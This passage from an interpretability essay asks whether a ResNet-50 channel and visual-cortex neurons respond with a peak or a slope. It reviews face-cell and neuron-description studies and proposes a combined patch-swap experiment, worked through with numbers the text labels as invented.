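If the column produces 8 and the foliage produces 6, the halfway mixture produces 7. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the activation for the mixture is also 7. When two input vectors excite the unit strongly, no mixture of them produces an activation below the lower of the two, so the unit can't have two separate peaks.

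A single slope is compatible with Hesse and colleagues' evidence that some channels receive clocks and cauliflowers through different inputs. Suppose a unit adds two inputs and subtracts 1, so its response rises steadily with their sum. A column that activates only the first input, (9, 0), and foliage that activates only the second, (0, 9), both give 8, and so does the mixture (4.5, 4.5).

ResNet-50 complicates this slightly. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, built it from blocks with a shortcut that carries each block's input past its layers. The network adds the shortcut to the layers' output, channel by channel, and only then applies the final ReLU. At the end of layer4, the value of channel 1680 at one position is therefore

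$$\tilde A = \sum_{i=1}^{512} w_i m_i + b + s$$

where the $m_i$ are the 512 activations in the block's middle layer and $s$ is channel 1680's own activation at the same position when it enters the block. Each convolution is also followed by batch normalisation, a rescaling step. After training it uses fixed numbers, so it only changes the values of $w$ and $b$. The unit is still affine, but it has 513 inputs, and a mixture has to include $s$ along with the rest. (In the first of layer4's three blocks the shortcut has to change the number of channels. It does this with another weighted sum, so the function stays affine there too.)

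The unit is not affine in the block's input as a whole, because the $m_i$ have passed through ReLUs inside the block. Its response can therefore have valleys and separate peaks one block further upstream, and also in pixel space.

The toy either-or unit shows how this happens. It responds to a column of strength $a$ or foliage of strength $b$, whichever is stronger, and no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ can do that. One intermediate unit is enough, however:

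$$\max(a,b) = a + \max(b-a,\,0)$$

The either-or unit's inputs are now $a$ and $\max(b-a,0)$, which are (8, 0) for a column and (0, 8) for foliage. The point halfway between them, (4, 4), still gives a response of 8. But an image with a column and foliage, each at strength 4, produces the inputs (4, 0) and a response of only 4. As the column fades out and the foliage fades in, the response dips from 8 to 4 and climbs back, even though it never dips along the straight line between the unit's two input vectors.

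A true peak requires two intermediate units. Suppose a unit should respond most strongly to stripes 5 pixels wide. One intermediate unit measures how much wider than 5 pixels the stripes are, and the other measures how much narrower they are. If the unit subtracts both values from 8, its response is 8 at the ideal width and 6 at a width of 3 or 7 pixels.

Whether a unit's response is a peak or a slope depends on the space in which it is described. Every convolutional unit's response is a slope in the space of the unit's own inputs, but it could be either in a space of images, so its shape there has to be measured.

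### Face cells that slope

Neuroscientists have made this measurement most carefully for faces. Cao (2025) contrasts feature-based models, in which each neuron responds to many faces that share certain visual features, with exemplar-based models, in which highly selective neurons represent particular people. An exemplar cell is a peaked unit if it responds less the more a face differs from the one that activates it most.

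*A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe* (Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone, 2009) reported that face cells' tuning to facial geometry was most often ramp-shaped. *The code for facial identity in the primate brain* (Chang and Tsao, 2017) then tested whether a single slope could explain how these cells respond to realistic faces. Chang and Tsao recorded from 205 cells in two monkeys, in parts of the inferotemporal cortex where face-selective cells are concentrated.

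The researchers first built a space of faces. They marked 58 landmarks on photographs of 200 people and recorded the landmarks' positions. They then warped every face to the same average shape and recorded the remaining differences, such as colouring. From these measurements they extracted 25 numbers for shape and 25 for appearance. Every point in this 50-dimensional space is a realistic face, and the monkeys saw 2,000 of them.

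Chang and Tsao averaged the faces that made each cell fire, and took the direction from the overall average face to this one as the cell's preferred axis. Responses rose steadily along the axis, from lowest at one end to highest at the other. But many kinds of cell would show this ramp, including some that also peak in other directions. To decide between the two models, Chang and Tsao measured responses at right angles to the axis. The curves were nearly flat, as the sloping model predicts, rather than bell-shaped, as the exemplar model predicts.

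They also fitted both models to the responses to 1,900 faces and used them to predict the responses to the other 100. Across 32 cells, the axis model explained an average of 57 percent of the variance and the exemplar model 42 percent. Noise in the recordings limited any model to about 71 percent.

The most direct test used faces made for each cell. While still recording from a cell, researchers calculated its preferred axis and generated 144 faces that varied along and across that axis. In 22 cells, the variation in response across the axis averaged only 8.5 percent of the variation along it, and faces that looked very different could produce the same response.

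This also explained some cells that had looked like detectors for particular people. One cell responded strongly to only a few faces, which did not obviously resemble one another. They were similarly far along the cell's axis but widely separated in other directions. Someone who saw only those faces might well have called the cell polysemantic.

The result doesn't exclude a peak very far from the average face. Suppose a cell prefers a point at (100, 0) and the faces all lie near (0, 0). Moving one step from (0, 0) towards the preferred point, to (1, 0), reduces the distance from 100 to 99, while moving one step sideways, to (0, 1), changes it only to 100.005. Among the faces, a distant peak therefore looks just like a slope. The exemplars in the fitted model could lie up to twice as far from the average face as real faces typically do, so the model could have fitted a peak within that range.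 A peak much further out would correspond to something hardly recognisable as a face, which would be hard to call the cell's stored example of a person.

Chang and Tsao found the same pattern in an artificial network they had trained to recognise 500 people. The axis model explained 80 percent of the variance in the responses of final-layer units, and the exemplar model explained 67.5 percent. The algebra of a single layer doesn't guarantee this result, because the face space is several layers upstream of those units. Chang and Tsao had thought that each unit might peak at one of the 500 people.

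### How far the single axis holds

Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary with the same title as Chang and Tsao's paper, object that the rival theory is a straw man. Researchers had long proposed that populations of cells represent faces jointly, and in their view nobody had seriously defended the idea of one neuron for each face. That seems a fair complaint about how people presented the discovery, but it matters less for comparing the models, because the exemplar model also allowed graded responses to many faces.

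The evidence in humans is less clear. In *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses*, Carlin and Kriegeskorte (2017) scanned people's brains as they looked at 24 computer-generated faces. In the fusiform face area, a model with ramp-shaped tuning did better than one with exemplar tuning, but so did a model that has no face space and is made of simple filters for local stripes and edges. Each point in a brain scan also averages over many neurons, so scans are a poor way to find the shape of a single neuron's response.

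The choice of faces could matter too. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* notes that earlier studies had tested the axis model only on unfamiliar faces. If the brain stores examples of individuals, we would expect to find them for familiar monkeys or people, not computer-generated strangers.

The most serious qualification comes from Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*. They showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, and calculated each face cell's preferred axis separately for the two sets, within a single space of AlexNet features. If each cell had a single slope through the whole space, the two axes should have matched, but they were uncorrelated. The object axes consistently pointed towards the faces, while the face axes pointed in many different directions.

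The difference developed over time. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, a cell's face axis roughly agreed with its object axis. Around 100 milliseconds, the face axis changed, and in 62 percent of cells in one face area it clearly reversed along the two main dimensions of the space. The object axis stayed the same. Chang and Tsao had counted spikes from 50 to 300 milliseconds, so their axes combined both periods.

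After the reversal, such a cell responds more to objects the closer they are to faces, but among faces it responds less to those further in the same direction. Measuring only faces would therefore show the opposite slope from measuring only objects. Over the whole range, the response rises and then falls, as it would around a peak. A slope in one set of images can thus be part of a more complicated shape in a larger set. This caution applies to channel 1680, whose top patches contain only columns and foliage.

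Artificial units may be simpler in this respect. Shi and colleagues ran the same analysis on units from the AlexNet layer that supplied the features. Each of these units has a single axis in that space by construction, and the units' face and object axes were correlated. ResNet-50 also has no counterpart to the change over time.

### Bell or ramp, depending on where the search ended

After their paired image searches, Wang and Ponce measured the shape of the response around the final image that BigGAN, the object generator, had produced for a recording site. They moved away from this image in both directions along 10 to 20 mutually perpendicular axes. Each axis had nine images, spaced so that, to a human eye, they differed from the final image by similar amounts. The monkeys saw each image five to seven times.

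The shapes depended on how well the search had gone. The percentages here cover only axes along which the firing rate changed significantly.

| Result of the search | Significant axes | Bell-shaped | Ramp-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the firing rate strongly | 342 | 52% | 12% |
| Did not | 103 | 25% | 36% |

Wang and Ponce explain this by comparing a neuron's tuning to a hill. Near the top, the ground falls away on both sides, while further down it slopes one way. On this account, a neuron whose response seems to form a ramp may just have a peak outside the images tested, and the ramps found in face cells could be the sides of such hills.

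The remaining curves were neither clearly bell-shaped nor clearly ramp-shaped. Of the 660 axes Wang and Ponce tested after the strong searches, only 27 percent gave bell-shaped curves, and 48 percent showed no significant change. With so few repetitions, they probably missed some weak effects. But these numbers would also fit a ridge, which is peaked in some directions and flat in others.

The generator's limits might also produce a bell-shaped curve. Suppose the images it can produce fill a disc with a radius of 10, and a purely sloping neuron's response equals the first coordinate. The response is highest, at 10, at the disc's rightmost point. Moving 30 degrees around the edge in either direction lowers it to 8.7, so the curve has a peak even though the neuron's response is a pure slope. BigGAN's images don't form a neat disc, and Wang and Ponce moved in straight lines through the generator's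 input space. Still, a search that raises a sloping neuron's response as far as the generator allows should end near the edge of what the generator can produce.

The same thing happens on the sphere of CLIP codes that Gupta and Kumar used. A response that rises steadily in one direction always has a highest point on the sphere's surface and falls away from it on every side. So channel 1680 would seem to peak at a prototype even if its activation rose steadily in one direction of CLIP's original space, before the rescaling to length one.

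### Neurons with a feature at each end

If the response is a slope, its low end may also be meaningful. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, looked for images that reduce a neuron's firing. They recorded from V1 and V4 in macaques and trained digital twins of the neurons on the recordings. They then used the twins that were accurate enough, covering 443 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, to predict each neuron's responses to 1.2 million photographs.

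Some neurons were nearly silent for most images and fired strongly for a few. Others fired substantially even when the monkey looked at a grey screen, so their activity could fall as well as rise. By the researchers' admittedly arbitrary cutoff, the second kind made up 71 percent of V1 neurons and 82 percent of V4 neurons.

In this larger group, the images with the lowest predicted responses resembled one another about as much as those with the highest did. A V4 neuron might respond strongly to one arrangement of contours or colours and fall below its baseline for another. Karantzas and colleagues checked the predictions on images that they had not used to train the twins. The recorded response to the image with the lowest predicted response was generally below baseline.

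They then placed about 200,000 images on a map for each neuron, using a model of how similar images look to people. One coordinate was an image's similarity to the neuron's least exciting images and the other its similarity to the most exciting ones. In V4, predicted activity changed fairly smoothly from one corner of the map to the other. A straight-line fit,

$$r \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1\, s_{\text{most}} + \beta_2\, s_{\text{least}}$$

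explained 23 percent of the variance on average for these neurons, compared with 4 percent when random images replaced both reference sets. Replacing either set alone also made the fit significantly worse. This is good evidence that both ends matter, but "approximately linear" is a generous description of a fit that leaves 77 percent unexplained. The responses in this test were also the twins' predictions, not recordings.

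The fit is a version of the axis model. The similarities are cosines, so they equal dot products when the codes have length one. If $z$ is an image's code and $m$ and $l$ are the codes of the most and least exciting images, the formula becomes $\beta_0 + z\cdot(\beta_1 m + \beta_2 l)$. This is a slope along a single direction that depends on both features.

Another of their findings may matter more for the patch swap. Images that strongly excite one neuron often resemble those that suppress another in the same area. Gupta and Kumar in effect assumed that their random donors, which excite unrelated units, would be neutral. If ResNet-50 resembles V4 in this respect, some of those patches may suppress the unit under study. The random condition would then be too low a baseline, and foliage could look better by comparison than it should.

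ReLU makes suppression harder to see in ResNet-50. It sets values of −1 and −6 to zero, so an image that suppresses the channel looks the same as one that barely misses the threshold. An experimenter could use the values before ReLU, which preserve the difference, to find the patches at the bottom of channel 1680's slope.

### Measurements that separate the shapes

The simplest test is to make a column more extreme than any in the dataset. A peaked unit's activation should fall once the image goes past the prototype, while a sloping unit's should keep rising. The test needs to control for contrast, because higher contrast tends to excite many units. Karantzas and colleagues held the overall contrast constant for each neuron, though they acknowledge that this doesn't completely equalise its effect. A sloping unit's activation will also fall eventually, if the image becomes so distorted that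 its features no longer resemble anything the earlier layers detect.

Moving sideways is more informative, but it requires estimating the slope's direction. If the estimate is off by 20 degrees, a step meant to be sideways also moves along the slope by about a third of its length, and a purely sloping unit will seem to have some sideways tuning. Chang and Tsao's flat curves are impressive partly because such errors would have made them less flat.

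Morphing an image gradually from a column to foliage can show whether a unit's response has a separate peak at each. In the worked example, the sloping unit responds with 8 to a column at (3, 0), foliage at (3, 8) and the midpoint at (3, 4). A unit with a peak at each cluster, with the same height and width as before, responds with 8 at both ends but only about 2 at the midpoint.

The result depends on how one picture is changed into the other. Averaging their pixels gives something like a double exposure, with each picture at half its normal contrast, and the activation could dip for that reason alone. A generator can produce more natural intermediate pictures, but different generators would produce different ones. Mixing the unit's direct inputs wouldn't test anything, because the activation can't dip between those mixtures' endpoints.

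Gupta and Kumar's swaps take their donors from existing photographs in the top 50, so none goes beyond the most extreme patch in the dataset. Swapping one column for another may change the patch in a sideways direction, but it also changes the patch's position along the slope. A swap between clusters goes straight from a column to foliage, with no intermediate steps.

Even the fall in activation after a non-aligned swap is consistent with both shapes. Suppose the foliage is a little less stark than the column, at (2, 8) instead of (3, 8). The sloping unit then responds to the foliage with 6, and so would a unit with two peaks if its foliage peak were 2 lower than its column peak. If the surroundings make no difference, replacing the column with the foliage lowers the activation by 2 in both units.

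## Which tests go further than a patch swap, and what have they found?

Gupta and Kumar took their aligned and non-aligned donors from a unit's top 50 patches, so they left two kinds of image untested. The first is ordinary columns, picked without regard to how strongly they excite channel 1680. If most of these barely excite the channel, "column" is a poor description of what it detects, even if every column in the top 50 does well in a swap. The second is anything that excites the channel slightly less than the top 50 do and looks like neither cluster, such as a striped shirt ranked 80th.

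### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) studies how researchers score verbal descriptions of units. Two of the scores correspond to these two gaps. Recall is the share of a unit's strongly activating images that fit the description. Precision is the share of images fitting the description that strongly activate the unit. (Some papers swap the two names.) A third score, intersection over union (IoU), is the number of images that both fit the description and strongly activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one.

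Suppose channel 1680 responds strongly to 100 of 10,000 photographs: 50 with columns, 40 with foliage and 10 with neither. The whole set contains 400 photographs of columns and 600 of foliage. These figures are invented.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Columns" | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| "Columns or foliage" | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Of the 1,000 photographs that fit the description "columns or foliage", 910 don't activate the channel strongly. Someone who looked only at strongly activating photographs would miss this and think the description excellent. Within the top 50, the description's recall is perfect by construction, because K-means assigns every patch to a cluster.

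Oikarinen and colleagues propose two tests of the scores themselves, both starting from a description that fits the unit well. The missing labels test removes the concept label from a random half of the images that have it, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds the label to random images until twice as many have it, which imitates one that is too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. They ran the tests on real units from vision and language models and on idealised units, and required the score to fall in more than 90 percent of cases.

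Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which ranks descriptions exactly as IoU does) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall never fell when they added labels. When they removed labels, precision fell for only 46 percent of real units, because a random half of the columns excites the unit about as often as all of them do.

The popular AUROC also failed the extra labels test, mostly because units respond to so few images. If a unit responds to exactly ten of 10,000 images, and all ten fit the description, giving ten other images the same label lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5 but the AUROC only from 1 to 0.9995. Results also depend on the choice of images. Correlation passed the extra labels test for 99.9 percent of real units when the images were a uniform sample, but for 60 percent when half of them came from the unit's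 top activations.

A patch swap can't detect either kind of error, because neither ordinary columns nor the striped shirt ever serve as donors.

### Editing a concept out of the picture

*From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) describes BrainTRACE, a system that looks for the images that a patch swap leaves out. It tests regions of the human brain instead of single neurons, using functional MRI, which estimates the activity in small cubes of the brain called voxels.

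Given a concept such as "person surfing", BrainTRACE generates 200 pictures of it. A language model then names ten related things that don't require a surfer, such as a beach, a wave or a man fishing, and an image generator makes ten pictures of each to serve as look-alikes. An editing model also alters 50 of the surfing pictures, each in ten ways that remove the surfer but keep as much of the rest as possible. Another model checks that the concept is gone. The final evaluation uses separate pictures made in the same way.

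Let $a(x)$ be a voxel's response to picture $x$, $\bar a_{\text{concept}}$ its average response to the $n$ pictures of the concept, and $\bar a_{\text{top 10}}$ its average response to the ten look-alikes that excite it most. The two specificity scores are

$$S_{\text{neg}} = \bar a_{\text{concept}} - \bar a_{\text{top 10}}, \qquad S_{\text{edit}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a(x_i) - \max_k a(x_{i,k})\right]$$

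where $x_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th edit of picture $x_i$, and in the second score $n$ counts only the pictures with edits. The overall score is the average of the two. If the surfing pictures average 2.0, the ten strongest look-alikes average 1.4 and the strongest edits average 1.2, the scores are 0.6 and 0.8, and the overall score is 0.7.

Only the edited version with the highest response counts, so an editing flaw that lowers the response to one version does no harm if another is clean. A flaw common to all ten versions would still matter.

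Golbari and colleagues tested 260 concepts. For one volunteer, they first picked regions with MindSimulator, an existing method that finds photographs of a concept and selects the voxels predicted to respond most strongly to them. In 73.4 percent of cases, the region responded strongly to the concept but had a negative specificity score, a result they count as a false positive. The supposed surfing region, for example, seems to respond to water, people or body posture. When they ranked voxels by specificity instead, false positives fell to 23 percent, and the share of concepts with a region that passed rose from 26.6 to 38.7 percent.

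The second pair of percentages adds up to only 61.7 because the new method assigns no region to the remaining concepts. Of the concepts it did assign a region, about 37 percent (23 out of 61.7) were still false positives.

The standard for avoiding the label "false positive" is also high. If responses to 100 look-alikes follow a bell curve, the top ten average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. A region could therefore respond to surfing 1.5 standard deviations more than to the average look-alike and still get a negative $S_{\text{neg}}$. This standard is fair for the claim that a region responds specifically to surfing, but it would be too strict for the claim that surfing tends to raise the response.

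### Which responses were real?

All these percentages come from voxel responses predicted by a model trained on earlier scans, because nobody was scanned while viewing the generated or edited pictures. The real scans come from an existing dataset in which each volunteer viewed about 10,000 photographs. Golbari and colleagues searched it for examples of each concept and its look-alikes, so they could calculate $S_{\text{neg}}$, but not $S_{\text{edit}}$, from measured responses.

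The table gives average scores for the 50 best concepts under each way of ranking voxels, in four volunteers. Scores are in standard deviations of a voxel's responses.

| How they ranked the voxels | Look-alikes, predicted | Look-alikes, measured | Edits, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindSimulator | −0.44 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| MindSimulator with checked photographs | −0.26 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Edits alone | 0.45 | 0.21 | 1.42 |
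| BrainTRACE without scanned look-alikes | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| Full BrainTRACE | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.98 |

The full BrainTRACE method scores 0.71 on real scans, against 0.27 for MindSimulator. But most of the improvement seems to come from including other real scans in the ranking. Without them, BrainTRACE scores 0.45, barely above MindSimulator's 0.41 once a model has checked that its photographs show the concept. Ranking by edits alone gives the best result on predicted edits and the worst on measured look-alikes. The edited pictures may reveal real differences that the available photographs can't show, or their predicted effects may come from errors in the prediction model. Scanning people while they look at the edited pictures would show which explanation is right.

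Golbari and colleagues also compared each region's score for its own concept with its scores for unrelated concepts. About 13 of the 260 regions would pass at the 5 percent level by chance. On predicted edits 101 passed, but on measured look-alikes only 47 did. They attribute many of the failures to a shortage of suitable photographs. The remaining errors often involved concepts that are hard to exclude, such as "sky", which was still plentiful in the look-alikes.

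Channel 1680 avoids the main difficulty, because we can run any edited picture through ResNet-50 and measure the channel's true activation. The surfing example also suggests removing the column from each photograph in ten ways, adding pictures of flagpoles, tree trunks and plain façades, and checking whether any of them excites the channel as much.

### Adding a concept instead of removing it

An experimenter can also add the feature to pictures that lack it. In *Prototypes of the Mind*, Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026) trained a model to describe each part of a photograph as a mixture of 1,000 learned visual patterns, which they call prototypes. A second model turned the altered mixtures back into pictures. Setting the face prototypes to zero removed faces and left most of the scene intact. Increasing them gave ordinary objects eye-like and mouth-like parts. Exchanging them between neighbouring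 areas moved a face across the picture.

Adding face prototypes produced a relative change of 0.81 in the predicted response of face-selective brain areas, compared with 0.24 for randomly chosen prototypes. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the predicted response is a weighted sum of the prototypes, and Chen and colleagues chose prototypes that the same model associated with face areas. The result mainly shows that the new pictures contain the prototypes they added. Chen and colleagues also caution that their prototypes need not correspond to anything the brain uses. For a network unit, though, the method would let experimenters add columns at any strength and in any place, without a square seam around them.

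### Images made from a description

If a description captures what excites a neuron, new images made from the description should excite it too. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tested this on neurons from macaque visual areas V1 and V4. They used digital twins to find the 15 photographs, out of 1.2 million, predicted to excite each neuron most. A language model wrote detailed captions for these photographs and summarised them in a short description, such as a glossy, dark, eye-like shape with a bright highlight. An image generator then produced new pictures from the description.

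Language models are poor at specifying precisely where a feature should go, so Lad and colleagues also rotated, resized and shifted each picture to find the version with the highest predicted response. For 96.1 percent of the 205 V4 neurons, the best picture beat 95 percent of natural photographs. The same search with random photographs achieved this for only 8.8 percent of neurons, so the adjustments can't explain the result. At the 99th percentile, the figures were 84.4 percent for the original pictures and zero for the random photographs.

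All of these responses are predictions by digital twins, and the 205 neurons are the 52 percent of recorded V4 neurons whose twins predicted well enough to use. Lad and colleagues point out that the captioner, the generator and the twin were all trained on similar photographs, so they may agree with one another even where the real neuron would respond differently.

The 95th percentile is also a low threshold. About 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs exceed it, whereas the description is based on the top 15, so a picture could pass and still excite the neuron far less than those 15 do.

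Even with real recordings, this test would show only that the described feature is sufficient for a strong response. Suppose an either-or neuron responds to columns and to foliage, but all 15 of its top photographs happen to show columns. The description will mention only columns, new pictures of columns will excite the neuron, and the description will pass even though it misses the response to foliage. A description that mentioned both would also pass with one good picture of a column, even if the neuron didn't respond to foliage.

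Oikarinen and colleagues make the same point about generated images in general. These images are examples that fit the description, but they don't show which other images fit it or what else excites the unit. Tests that use them therefore tend to favour descriptions that are too narrow. A possible remedy is to measure precision on generated images and recall on ordinary photographs, then combine the two.

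Lad and colleagues also described what suppresses each neuron. In V4, pictures made from these descriptions lowered the predicted response below the 5th percentile in 97.6 percent of the neurons tested. In V1 they did so in only 56.6 percent, perhaps because precise orientations and stripe widths are hard to put into words. A unit that detects thin vertical stripes could be hard to describe for the same reason.

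### Removing the named object for ResNet-50 units

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to artificial networks, including ResNet-50. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation becomes the concept's score. The language model then receives the scores so far and proposes a new concept, and the process usually runs for ten rounds.

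One unit, number 1255 in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise places, started with "pool table" at 0.88 and "dumbbell" at 0.72. In the third round the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and became the label. The later proposals were mostly bars and weights. A final attempt to cover everything, "table-based exercise", scored only 0.66. The unit may respond to both weightlifting and pool tables, but the search focused on weightlifting and left pool tables unexplained. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

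A label can be very good at producing high activations but poor at predicting the unit's response to ordinary photographs. For 100 units of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, a generated picture of the label activated the unit more than a random photograph did 97 percent of the time. But the average correlation between how well a photograph matched the label and how strongly it activated the unit was only about 0.08. The low correlation may be partly due to the model that judged the match.

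Zaigrajew and colleagues then used an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from photographs that excited the unit. Removing a volcano or a steam train cut the corresponding units' activation to nearly zero. This test goes further than covering the object with a grey square, because the editing model fills the gap with plausible scenery.

The editing often went wrong, however. Sometimes the model left part of the object or changed unrelated parts of the picture. The edited picture could also have a different resolution from the original, and tests on larger numbers of photographs showed that this could lower the activation by itself. A drop after editing may therefore mean that the label is right or that the editing damaged the picture. Asking the model to remove something irrelevant, such as a lamp post, would help to separate the two. If removing the lamp post lowers the volcano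 unit's activation as much as removing the volcano does, the drop isn't due to the volcano's absence.

### What a replacement adds

Replacing a patch always removes the old content and adds new content at the same time. This matters for units that respond to the absence of something, as Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) show in *What is Missing?*. They say a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept lowers its activation. In their example, a network gives a picture a higher Irish setter score when the picture lacks a snout typical of other breeds. A single layer can do this with a positive weight for setter features and a negative weight for the wrong snout.

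Gupta and Kumar's aligned donors could have raised the activation by removing something that suppressed it. If a parked car in front of the original column was suppressing channel 1680, a donor column without a car would raise the activation, even if the two columns were equally good. Hesse and colleagues suggest searching for the images that give a unit its lowest value before ReLU. An experimenter could then check whether the features in those images appear in the host or donor patches.

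The choice of replacement can change the size of an effect. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) measured features that respond to written text in a model that processes both images and language. Their activation fell by 37 percent when the replacement was a plain grey image, 29 percent when it was random noise, and only 17 percent when it was another image from the same set, probably because many of those images also contained writing. A random donor for channel 1680 may similarly contain a few vertical lines.

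### A design that combines these tests

No single test can separate all the explanations for Gupta and Kumar's result, but a combination can come close. A combined experiment would use channel 1680 and start with 200 photographs of columns and 200 of foliage, chosen by label regardless of activation. Running them through the network would show how often ordinary members of each category excite the channel. The photographs would then serve as donors alongside the top 50 patches.

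The experimenter puts each donor into 40 new photographs, half of buildings and half of gardens, also chosen without looking at the activation. None should contain other columns or clumps of leaves, so the gardens would be mostly lawns and paths. Every patch then appears in both matched and mismatched surroundings. The same donors also replace patches in the original top 50 photographs, with columns replacing foliage and foliage replacing columns. The main comparison is between columns and foliage with equal native activations.

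Treating the border in three ways (unblended, blurred and colour-matched) helps separate the effect of the seam from that of the scene. Crossing 450 donors with 40 new photographs and the three border treatments requires 54,000 runs, which would take about 17 seconds at the speed Jain and colleagues reported for ResNet-50.

The next step is to look for strong activators far from both clusters. One source is a much larger collection of photographs, with everything close to either cluster in CLIP's space removed. Another is an image search like the one that produced varied exciting inputs for mouse neurons, with an added penalty for resembling columns or foliage. LINE would also be easy to adapt, since its language model already receives a list of concepts that it must not propose again, and "column", "foliage" and their synonyms could be added to that list. A search that finds nothing is weaker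 evidence than one that succeeds, because the right image may be hard to generate.

Finally, the experimenter silences one group of the channel's inputs at a time. A method such as PURE can identify the inputs that contribute most when the channel responds to columns. The experimenter then removes the column signal by replacing those inputs' contributions with their average over random photographs, and can do the same for foliage. For direct inputs, they can recalculate the channel's sum from stored values, but inputs further upstream would need new runs.

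A test that removes inputs also needs a baseline, since removing any large group of them is likely to change the activation. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) shows one way to provide it. The study swaps the activations of selected neurons between human-written and AI-written texts, in both directions, to test whether those neurons are sufficient to produce a prediction and partly necessary to maintain it. As a baseline, it repeats the swaps with 20 random sets of the same number of neurons.

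The main explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Columns compared with equally strong foliage | Ordinary columns | Strong activators far from both clusters | After silencing the column inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate features | Equal in both scenes | Most excite the channel | Few | Columns fail, foliage still works |
| One shared feature | Equal in both scenes | Only those with the feature do | Many, all with the feature | Both fail |
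| Columns only; surroundings put foliage on the list | Columns higher in both scenes | Most do | Few | Columns fail; foliage did little anyway |
| Patch and scene together | Columns higher in buildings, foliage higher in gardens | Most do, in buildings | Few | Columns fail, foliage still works |
| Two features plus a seam effect | As in the row above, but the difference shrinks with blending | Most do | Few | Columns fail, foliage still works |

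Gupta and Kumar claim that such a unit is polysemantic and that it responds "specifically" to a particular prototype. Only the patch-and-scene row fits both claims, though a real unit may combine several rows. The design also doesn't show whether the response is a peak or a slope. Testing that would require morphing and more extreme columns.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the experimenter selects columns and foliage patches with a native activation of about 8 (an invented figure) and pastes them into the new photographs.

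| Donor | Unblended, building | Unblended, garden | Blended, building | Blended, garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column | 7.4 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Foliage | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 6.8 |

With unblended patches, columns score 2.4 higher than equally strong foliage in buildings but 0.8 lower in gardens. The average gap is $(2.4-0.8)/2 = 0.8$, and the interaction is $2.4-(-0.8) = 3.2$. Someone who tested only unblended patches in buildings might conclude that the channel prefers the column prototype.

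With blended borders, the response to columns is higher by 1.4 in buildings and by 0.2 in gardens. The average gap is still 0.8, but the interaction has dropped from 3.2 to 1.2. So at least 2.0 of the original interaction came from the border, assuming that blending didn't damage the features. The other 1.2 could be a response to the scene or to any remaining seam.

A regression can use all the donors instead of only the matched ones:

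$$R = \beta_0 + \beta_1 N + \beta_2 K + \beta_3 H + \beta_4 K H + \text{error}$$

Here $R$ is the response after pasting, and $N$ is the donor's native activation. $K$ is $+\tfrac12$ for a column and $-\tfrac12$ for foliage, and $H$ is $+\tfrac12$ for a building and $-\tfrac12$ for a garden. With this coding, $\beta_2$ is the average gap between equally strong donors, and $\beta_4$ is the interaction. In the example, $\beta_2$ is 0.8 with either border, while $\beta_4$ falls from 3.2 to 1.2. $R$ should be the value before ReLU, since many ordinary patches would otherwise score zero. To estimate uncertainty, the experimenter should resample whole donors and whole host photographs instead of individual swaps.

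The other tests change the interpretation suggested so far, that the channel detects two separate features, with a seam effect and a modest preference for columns. Only 25 of the 200 ordinary columns excite the channel strongly. Of those 25, 22 are fluted, though the full sample has 60 fluted columns and 140 smooth ones. The search away from the clusters finds striped shirts, radiators and corrugated iron, with activations of 6 to 7.

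Silencing the inputs that respond to columns lowers the channel's average response to blended columns from 7.3 to 1.9 and to foliage from 6.5 to 1.6. Silencing random groups of inputs of the same size lowers both by about 0.5. If the channel had separate inputs for the two features, its response to foliage would have stayed near 6.5. Thin vertical stripes now explain most of the results. The average gap of 0.8 between columns and foliage might remain because stripes in foliage often continued past the edge of the original crop, so those patches lost more when they moved to a new photograph.

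The new description still has to predict the channel's response to ordinary photographs. In the first example, 100 of the 10,000 photographs excite the channel strongly. If 300 of the 10,000 contain thin vertical stripes, including 85 of those 100, "thin vertical stripes" has a recall of 0.85, a precision of 0.28 and an IoU of 0.27. That is three times the IoU of "columns or foliage", but 215 striped photographs still don't excite the channel strongly. The next experiment would vary the spacing, contrast and length of the stripes to find out why.
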